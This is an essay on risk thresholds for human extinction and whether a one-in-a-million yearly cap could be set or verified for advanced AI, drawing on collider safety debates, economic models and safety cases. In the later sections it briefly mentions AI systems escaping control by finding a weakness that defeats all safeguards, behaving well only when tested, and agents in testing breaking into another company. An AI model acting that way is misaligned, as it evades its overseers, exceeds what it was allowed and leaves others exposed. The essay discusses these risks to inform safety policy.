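The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts worldwide deaths at 170,000 a day in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is about 62 million a year, so the average person's chance of dying in a given year is about 1 in 129, or 7,800 in a million. An extra risk of one in a million would hardly change it.

The natural risk of extinction is much smaller. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres across has a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting the Earth each year. Since some people might survive, he puts the yearly risk of extinction from an impact at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. A cap of 1 in a million permits 100 to 1,000 times that risk.

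Both comparisons are correct. They differ so much because nearly all of the 62 million deaths happen separately, while other people live on. Someone who cares only about each person's chance of survival will find the first more relevant, and someone who thinks extinction is a special kind of loss will prefer the second. Choosing a background therefore doesn't settle the dispute about the cap.

Asteroids are only one natural danger. In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated a limit on all of them together from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly probability of extinction is m, the chance of surviving that long is

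(1 − m)^200,000

"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" (2019) estimates limits on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, based on humans having survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be about 10%. The paper concludes that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

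The second figure, about 11 in a million, is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that nature already exposes humanity to 11 times the cap. Humanity would have had an 82% chance of surviving for 200,000 years if the natural risk were one in a million a year, and a 99.98% chance if it were one in a billion. Survival was likely in both cases, so it is only weak evidence about which is true. The researchers also warned that the bound does not limit the risk from dangers our ancestors never faced.

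The cap's effect on humanity's prospects depends on the natural risk of extinction, which is unknown. Growiec and Prettner (2026) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a constant yearly risk of m gives humanity an expected future of 1 ÷ m years. If the natural risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, adding a yearly one-in-a-million risk from AI shortens that future from 100,000 years to about 91,000. If the natural risk is one in a billion, the same addition shortens it from a billion years to about a million.

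### The asteroid test

Some people use the natural risk as a limit. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than about one in a billion a year, the lower end of Kent's range. A stricter version requires it to be much smaller. Kent reports that several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed using the test to justify the risk bounds for their colliders. The main bound from Dar's group, 2 in a billion a year, would narrowly fail it. A cap of one in a million would fail by a factor of 1,000. Russell's proposed limit for AI covers the same range as Kent's asteroid estimate.

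The best argument for the test is that a risk much smaller than the natural one barely shortens humanity's expected future. A government worried about extinction would do better to spend its money on reducing the larger risk.

Kent says that many thoughtful people find some version of this reasonable, but he sees no reason why one risk should justify another that people could easily avoid. He imagines an industry that kills 10,000 people a year, none of whom chose to accept the risk, and defends itself by pointing out that far more people die naturally. In a world of 8 billion people, each person's yearly risk from this industry would be 1.25 in a million. That is close to the cap, so his objection also applies to anyone who defends the cap by comparing it with ordinary mortality.

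He also objects that the test treats the asteroid risk as unavoidable or small enough to tolerate, although people could build defences against asteroids. A British task force judged the risk from smaller asteroids intolerable. If a defence system cut the asteroid risk a hundredfold, the test's limit on every artificial risk would also fall a hundredfold, although none of those risks had grown.

Like a cap on individual risk, the test would have to cover the combined extinction risk from all artificial sources. Some people would compare new risks with all existing ones, including nuclear war. That version is looser, because each new danger raises the limit for the next one.

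### Compton's three in a million

Arthur Compton reportedly set the limit for the atomic bomb tests at a three-in-a-million chance of global catastrophe, far above the asteroid risk. According to Pearl Buck's interview with him, calculations had shown that the chance was slightly lower, so the tests could go ahead.

The calculation probably never existed. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and Kent finds their arguments against it convincing. The three physicists mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, but gave no number for it and no basis for calculating one. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the bomb project, about Compton's figure. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too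 large".

Buck might also have misunderstood Compton, though Kent thinks this unlikely because Compton apparently never corrected a story that made him look reckless. If Compton gave the figure, it is evidence of what risk one senior scientist thought acceptable to win a war, but not of how dangerous the tests were. The figure was a limit on a single project, equal to three years of exposure at the yearly cap. People in neutral countries and in Japan would have shared the risk without any say in the decision.

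### The price of a small risk

Compton's example suggests that a large enough benefit can justify a higher limit. Kent partly accepts this. He allows that a collider experiment might lead to discoveries that save many lives, and that the chance of this could be larger than the 1 in a quadrillion risk he derived from radiation policy. But he points out that benefits can make a risk worth taking without making it negligible, so supporters have to argue that the benefits justify the risk.

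Economists often make such comparisons with the *value of a statistical life*. This is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. At that value, a one-in-a-million risk costs each person

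$10,000,000 × 0.000001 = $10

For 8 billion people, the total is $80 billion a year. It is the same for 8,000 scattered deaths as for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, because the formula does not include the correlation between deaths. A technology that carried this chance of extinction would pass the test if its benefits were worth more than $10 per person per year.

Scheffler's argument gives a reason to doubt the method's assumption that people would pay the same to avoid dying alone as to avoid dying with everyone else. The method also works only for small risks. It implies that each person would pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk, which is more than most people own, so economists need a different model for the much larger risks that some people expect from AI.

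### Economic growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked under what conditions society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. In his simplest model, a planner decides how many years to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth another year's risk, which happens when

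value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

Consumption here means everything a person buys and uses. The left side rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

The Digital Speaker's *AI*, a short summary of Jones's work, describes a case with 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, so the right side is 10. Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The left side reaches 10 when people are about 55 times richer, which takes 40 years. By then the total chance of extinction is about one in three.

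That answer depends heavily on risk aversion, the number economists use to describe how quickly extra wealth loses its value. In the case above, it is 1. If it is 2, the planner stops after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side starts at 5, and the planner never uses the AI.

The planner would accept an AI that just met the cap at either level of risk aversion. With a yearly risk of one in a million and 10% growth, a planner with a risk aversion of 2 would use the AI for about 96 years, and one with a risk aversion of 1 would use it for about a million years. Even an AI that raised growth by only 0.001% a year would be worth starting. But the formula includes only the lives of the people who die in the extinction, so a planner who also counted future generations would stop sooner.

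Growiec and Prettner reach more cautious conclusions with a similar model. They compare a world in which people stay in charge and the economy grows at 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over the main decisions and growth may reach 30%. They ask what chance of immediate extinction a planner should accept to get the faster growth. In another version, the yearly risk rises as people consume more, up to a ceiling. The table shows their results with 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, which means the planner gives wellbeing about 3% less weight for each year it lies in the future.

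| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Highest acceptable ceiling on yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 8.9% |
| 1 | 45% | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 88 in a million |
| 2 | about 1 in 87,000 | 0.36 in a million |

When risk aversion is above 1, no amount of wealth can raise wellbeing past a certain maximum. At 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the slower-growing world provides 99.72% of the wellbeing in the faster one. The remaining 0.28% is too small a gain for the planner to accept a larger chance of extinction.

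A yearly cap of one in a million is stricter than necessary if risk aversion is 1.5 and too lenient if it is 2. Studies of how people spend and save support values in this range, but Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that those values may not describe how willing humanity should be to risk extinction. They note that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than of everyone's, since a family or a species can survive the loss of one person.

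The result also depends on how much the planner discounts future wellbeing. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept *certain* extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over. Wellbeing that far away has 0.28% of its present weight, so losing all of it counts the same as a 0.28% chance of extinction today. Anyone who thinks that people born in 200 years matter as much as people alive now should reject this result.

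AI could also reduce other risks of extinction, for example by helping to develop vaccines or prevent nuclear war. If those risks totalled 1 in 100,000 a year, an AI that cut them by a tenth would offset a one-in-a-million yearly risk from the AI itself. A cap on AI's risk alone could then forbid a system that would leave humanity no worse off. Growiec and Prettner accept that such benefits would favour developing AI, but warn that AI could also help people design deadly pathogens or make nuclear war more likely.

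### Longer lives for people now alive

Bostrom considers a different benefit in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence: Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. He asks when launching AI far more capable than humans would be best for people now alive, leaving aside future generations. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone alive today will die anyway unless medicine advances enormously.

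In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live for another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure x, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years instead of 1,360, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

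The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the AI safer. If m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before the launch, m₁ the risk after a successful one, and r the yearly rate at which safety research reduces the chance of failure, it is best to launch when that chance has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If m₀ is 1 in 40 and m₁ is 1 in 1,400, as he assumes, and research cuts the chance of failure by 10% a year, this comes to about 19%. But a yearly death risk of 1 in 40 is about three times today's rate of 1 in 129. Most people die in old age, so fewer people would die during a wait of a few years than the model implies. Using today's rate lowers the figure to about 6%.

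Both figures are far above one in a million. If the chance of failure started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, it would take about 116 years to reach one in a million, by which time almost everyone now alive would be dead. For people who care only about their own lifespan and expect superintelligence to extend it so much, the cap would be much too strict. Bostrom finds that discounting the future, or valuing each extra year of life less than the one before, usually lengthens the best delay without making it very long.

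People care about more than their own lifespan, however. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. The person who replied accepted that people have such preferences but defended studying one part of ethics at a time. Bostrom says that his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own.

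### Consent to a risk nobody can avoid

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A patient can refuse an operation, and if it goes wrong, nobody else dies. A developer who launches a superintelligent AI makes the choice for everyone, and people who object cannot escape the risk.

Adding up benefits can hide this problem. Suppose an AI carries a one-in-a-million yearly risk of extinction and brings 1 billion people $8,000 each per year. The total benefit is $8 trillion, a hundred times the $80 billion cost of the risk. But the other 7 billion people each bear a $10 risk and get nothing. The winners could compensate them with $70 billion, less than 1% of the gains, but the AI passes the test whether or not they do.

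The same objection applies to Bostrom's model. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. This assumes that they would receive the new medicine. Someone who would not receive it gains no extra years from a successful launch, so their highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to zero. Bostrom notes that the leading country and the developers might benefit more than others, but sets this question aside.

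A model of someone's interests cannot replace their consent, because even people who stand to gain may not agree. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Yet he is 58, older than most people alive, so Bostrom's model suggests he should be less willing than most to wait.

The people who make the decision may also be unusually willing to take risks. Growiec and Prettner think that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably decide, and that they may fear extinction much less than the average person does. In their model, a leader with a risk aversion of 1 would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction, about 160 times what someone with a risk aversion of 1.5 would accept.

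Requiring everyone's agreement would go too far, though, because it would rule out driving, which puts pedestrians at some risk without their consent, and would let a single person veto any new power station. Societies usually settle for less, such as a decision by an elected government and some share in the benefits for the people at risk. Neither is easy to arrange for AI, because no government represents all 8 billion people.

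A regulator could instead set a stricter limit for people who gain nothing. Vrijling's formula for Dutch hazards already does this by multiplying the limit by 1 for driving and by 0.01 for a factory that brings its neighbours no benefit. If the right yearly limit were 1 in a million for an AI as useful to each person as a car, the same ratio would give a limit of 1 in 100 million for an AI that benefited only its owners.

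Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, a government that postponed it would be choosing for patients who die waiting. Kent's objection to the asteroid test suggests an answer, since he distinguishes natural dangers from avoidable risks that someone deliberately imposes on others. People who reject that distinction will count the deaths from waiting in full. A government can also end a delay if voters change their minds, but extinction is irreversible. But Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, and ending the ban later would not help those who had already died.

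## Whether anyone can show that such a limit is met

Developers would have to show that their AI systems met whichever limit a government chose. Regulators of ordinary hazards can compare risk estimates with accident records, but no such records can exist for human extinction. A developer claiming that an AI system has less than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing extinction therefore has to rely on theory, indirect evidence or expert judgement. The chance that one of these is wrong can easily be much higher than one in a million.

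### Why a shared risk leaves nothing to count

If AI exposed everyone to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death every year, investigators could in principle count the roughly 8,000 deaths. If the true risk were twice the limit, they would find about 16,000 and know within a year that the limit had been exceeded. If the risk were instead shared, so that either everyone died or no one did, they would almost certainly count no deaths in a given year, whether the chance of extinction that year was one in a million, one in a thousand or zero.

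A regulator could still ask how many years without extinction would be enough to support the limit. If the yearly probability p stays constant, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. By the usual statistical standard, the record supports a limit at 95% confidence if a risk at that limit would have had at most a 5% chance of leaving humanity alive for so long:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

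n ≥ 3 ÷ p

Under the *rule of three* in statistics, showing with 95% confidence that a small yearly risk is below 1 in *n* takes about 3*n* years without the event. Showing that a limit of one in a million is met would therefore take about 3 million years without extinction, 15 times the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* is known to have survived. Russell's limits of 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion would take 300 million to 3 billion years. Ten years of safe use would rule out only yearly risks above about 26%, and a century only those above about 3%.

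Even these figures hold only if the risk is constant. Developers keep releasing more capable models, so ten safe years with earlier systems would be weak evidence that the next one is safe.

Airlines collect evidence faster because they fly many aircraft at once. If 10,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, they log 30 million hours in total, and after a crash the other aircraft keep flying and investigators are alive to find the cause. Running many AI systems at once does not help in the same way. If 3 million systems ran for a year without causing extinction, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in a million on each system's annual risk. But if each system had an independent risk of that size, their combined chance of causing extinction in a year would be about 95%.

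Past survival is also hard to interpret because people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived. Ord and colleagues report that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised this problem in 2005 with the argument that particle colliders must be safe because the Earth has survived similar natural collisions. Even if such collisions destroyed most planets, anyone alive to study the question would be on a planet that survived, with much the same evidence as we have.

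Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 1 in a trillion a year. Some philosophers would reply that survival is evidence of safety anyway, because it is more likely if the risk is low. This dispute hardly matters for AI, because advanced systems haven't existed long enough for our survival to be much evidence either way.

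### What the Moon's survival showed about a collider

Physicists looked for a natural version of their experiment to make up for the missing record. The two groups that reviewed the Brookhaven collider focused mostly on whether smashing gold nuclei together might create a killer strangelet that would destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions on the Moon for about 5 billion years. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, and its surface contains iron.

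Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, estimated that about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei had taken place on the Moon, compared with about 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in ten years at the collider. If such collisions could easily make dangerous strangelets, a strangelet should have destroyed the Moon long ago.

To turn this into a number, the physicists had to decide which lunar collisions were similar enough to the collider's, because iron is lighter than gold and most cosmic rays have less energy than the collider's beams. A cosmic ray also hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet it produced would fly off at high speed and might break up in the lunar soil. In the collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave a strangelet almost at rest. To allow for this difference, the physicists assumed that only one strangelet in a million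 would survive on the Moon. The table gives their revised results.

| Lunar collisions treated as equivalent | Effective number over the Moon's life | Upper bound on the chance of catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10^22 | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10^17 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, collider energy | 2 × 10^16 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, collider energy | 2 × 10^11 | 1 (no protection) |

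The Moon's survival therefore gives either a very strong bound or none at all, depending on the assumptions. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent notes that the number of gold nuclei in cosmic rays at these energies is extrapolated from measurements at lower energies. Dar's group, the other team of physicists, wrote in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that one version of the Moon argument gave a figure of "only" about 1 in 1,000 for five years of running.

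Dar's group also considered a worst case in which every strangelet made on the Moon would break up. They turned to collisions in space, which could make slow strangelets that drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see too few such explosions for this to happen often. But a strangelet might last long enough to destroy the Earth and still decay in space before it reached a star. Busza and colleagues thought these worst cases required bending the laws of physics, and they trusted their theoretical arguments more.

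All these figures are upper bounds, not estimates. Busza's group set each bound at the level of risk that would have produced, on average, one dangerous strangelet on the Moon. Much higher risks are hard to reconcile with the Moon's survival, but any lower risk, including zero, is consistent with it.

The bounds are also weaker than they look. If the average number of dangerous strangelets was one, the Moon still had about a 37% chance (e^−1) of meeting none, so its survival would not be surprising. Reaching 95% confidence requires an average of three (the rule of three), which makes each bound three times higher.

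Kent suspects that a related mistake led Busza's group to say, in their first version, that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Let q be the chance of catastrophe at the collider. On the assumptions behind that bound, the Moon should have met an average of 10,000 × q dangerous strangelets, so its chance of surviving was

e^(−10,000 × q)

| Chance of catastrophe at the collider, q | Average number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon | Chance that the Moon survives |
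|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 10,000 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 99% |

If catastrophe at the collider were almost certain, the Moon's chance of surviving would have more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point. Kent guesses that the physicists assumed such a tiny number ruled out small risks too. But the Moon's chance of survival depends exponentially on the risk at the collider, so making that risk 10,000 times smaller raises the chance of survival to 37%. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain catastrophe, which nobody had feared, but leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance quite possible.

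### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Even a correct-looking calculation gives the risk only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Ord and colleagues split the true probability into two parts:

probability of catastrophe = (calculated risk × chance that the argument is sound) + (risk if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of 1 in a billion. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is

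(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A smaller calculated risk would barely change the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. With that figure and the same two assumptions about flaws, the total would still be about one in a million.

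A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. Physics may be more reliable, but papers can also contain serious errors without being retracted. The strangelet calculation by Dar's group took about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would make the overall chance of error about 0.3%. Kent's own paper misstated one of the collider bounds by a factor of two, an error he corrected in 2015.

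Experts can also calculate correctly from a model that leaves something out. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Sometimes the underlying theory is incomplete, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. The Brookhaven collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the gap in its safety argument.

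One objection is that an error could just as well mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They also apply the argument to their own work. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong, and that people should therefore take the 1 in a billion figure at face value, the combined estimate would still be about 1 in 10 million.

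The hardest number to defend is the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A collider could still be safe even if the argument were flawed, and several unlikely things would have to be true at once for a strangelet to cause a catastrophe. Someone could reasonably put this probability far below 1 in 1,000. But if the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, a limit of 1 in 100 million requires this probability to be below 1 in 100,000, and Kent's limit of 1 in a quadrillion requires it to be below 1 in a trillion.

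A second, independent argument helps much more than a more precise calculation. If two arguments each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the calculated risk is 1 in a billion, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if both arguments were flawed, the total risk is about 2 in a billion.

The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used this approach. It argued that any black holes would decay, that any that did not would probably keep an electric charge that made them easier to stop, and that stable, neutral ones would already have destroyed certain stars. But such arguments may share assumptions. Kent warns that the bounds from the Moon and the theoretical case against strangelets are not independent, because the bounds also rely on theory.

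### Estimates of the risk from AI

Nothing like advanced AI has occurred in nature, so there is no evidence equivalent to the Moon's survival. Much of the evidence is expert opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. More recent estimates also vary. Coleman and colleagues (2026) cite a median of 6% for extinction from any cause this century, while Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance at over 10% within a decade.

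These numbers depend heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every *task* and others when machines could fully automate every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two questions are very similar. The forecast for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Grace and colleagues warn that AI experts are not necessarily skilled at forecasting.

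Disagreement among experts makes a strict limit hard to meet, even if most of them think the risk is tiny. Suppose nine experts put the yearly risk of extinction at 1 in a billion and one puts it at 1 in 100. Their average is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times a cap of 1 in a million. To bring the average below the cap, a regulator would have to give the pessimist less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and few people could justify that much confidence about a new technology.

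In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of threat to civilisation or human survival. They found that there was no single best method of estimating these risks and that researchers often cited poorly made estimates when better ones existed. They recommend structured ways of questioning experts, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts typically revise their answers after seeing the group's.

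Some researchers extrapolate from smaller disasters. Suppose AI accidents that kill 1,000 or more people happened once every ten years. If the frequency were inversely proportional to the death toll, the yearly chance of an accident that killed all 8 billion people would be 1 in 80 million. If it were inversely proportional to the square root of the death toll, the chance would be 1 in 28,000. The cap of one in a million lies between these results. Data on small accidents might not show which pattern continues up to extinction, and extinction might also happen in a completely different way from any smaller accident.

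Another method, common in nuclear safety, breaks a catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites two proposals from 2025, one by Wisakanto and colleagues and one by Campos and colleagues, that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation to AI. The paper says such work remains limited, and that rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus.

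Multiplying the probabilities works only if the steps are independent. If an AI system has three independent safeguards and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all three fail that year is 1 in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI finds one weakness that defeats all three, the total rises to about 1 in 1,000. Unlike a nuclear reactor, an AI trying to escape control might deliberately look for such a weakness.

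Modelling can still be useful without producing a final number. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a risk model correctly predicts smaller, more common disasters. If a risk model for AI predicted one minor escape from a test environment per decade and three happened in a year, the developer would know that something was wrong with the model. They also recommend that one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while another tries to show that there is a danger, and that each team then criticise the other's work.

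### What a safety case can establish

Some AI researchers want developers to write *safety cases*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can be deadly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the risk is not unacceptable. A safety case therefore needs a standard of acceptable risk, which could be one in a million.

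A safety case is easiest to make for a system that has no plausible way to cause extinction. Nobody needs three million years of evidence to accept that a spam filter is safe, for example. This argument weakens as systems learn to write software, carry out long plans or help with biology. A developer then has to argue that safeguards would stop a system that might otherwise be able to do great harm.

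Tests can support part of that argument. If a model goes through 3 million tests without a dangerous failure, the rule of three supports a failure rate below one in a million per test. But at that rate, a model that performed a billion tasks a year could still fail up to 1,000 times, and the tests would not show how likely a failure was to end in extinction. The result also holds only if the tests resemble real use. A model that could recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

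Safeguards can fail even when their designers expect them to hold. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this incident as one reason to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Another is preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming OpenAI model, might reach the company's highest level of cyber risk. Stronger safeguards probably make extinction less likely. But a developer can cut the risk tenfold without knowing whether it fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 or from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million.

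A safety case can show that a developer has considered the known routes to disaster, and it gives outsiders an argument they can challenge. To show that the yearly chance of extinction is below one in a million, it would also have to establish that an important mistake is extremely unlikely or would almost never lead to extinction.

### Whether to keep a limit that nobody can verify

Engineers often use targets that they cannot check directly. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying 30 million hours a year would need a century without a catastrophic failure to support the claim that it meets the US aviation limit of 1 in a billion per hour. The limit is still useful because engineers who have to meet it add backup systems and look for faults that could disable them all. A one-in-a-million limit could push AI developers to do the same, since no single safeguard is likely to be reliable enough.

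A limit also requires the developer to show that an AI system is safe. Otherwise, critics may have to prove that it is dangerous before anyone stops it. Putting the burden on the developer seems fair when the developer chooses to create the risk and everyone else has to bear it. Kent objected to using risk analysis to justify an experiment that scientists had already decided to run.

Rough estimates can also be enough to show that a developer has *not* met the burden of proof. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support them when they warned of a fault before its fatal launch. It argues that decision-makers often have to rely on imprecise and contested probabilities. If informed experts disagree about whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 10%, a regulator can conclude, without settling the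 dispute, that nobody has shown it to be below one in a million.

The main objection is that an unverifiable limit can encourage false precision. A developer under pressure to report a risk below one in a million could reach that figure by multiplying enough optimistic guesses. Officials might then trust the figure more than an honest statement that nobody knows the risk. Compton's figure of three in a million for the atomic bomb reached the public as if someone had calculated it. The UK's Health Protection Agency dropped its limit for rare natural events partly because estimates were unreliable.

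If regulators instead refused to accept weak evidence, the limit might work as a ban on advanced AI. Some people would welcome that, but a legislature should then openly debate the ban and what people would lose from delay. A ban that depends on a standard of proof also falls hardest on developers who admit their uncertainty.

Regulators could avoid some of these problems by using the limit as a target and enforcing conditions that inspectors can check. For example, they could require several safeguards that do not share a weakness, independent attempts to defeat them, and a halt to training after a serious escape. If a developer failed to meet these conditions, everyone could see it. But meeting them would not prove that the risk was below one in a million, and regulators would have to say so, because the public might otherwise assume that passing an inspection meant the risk had been measured.
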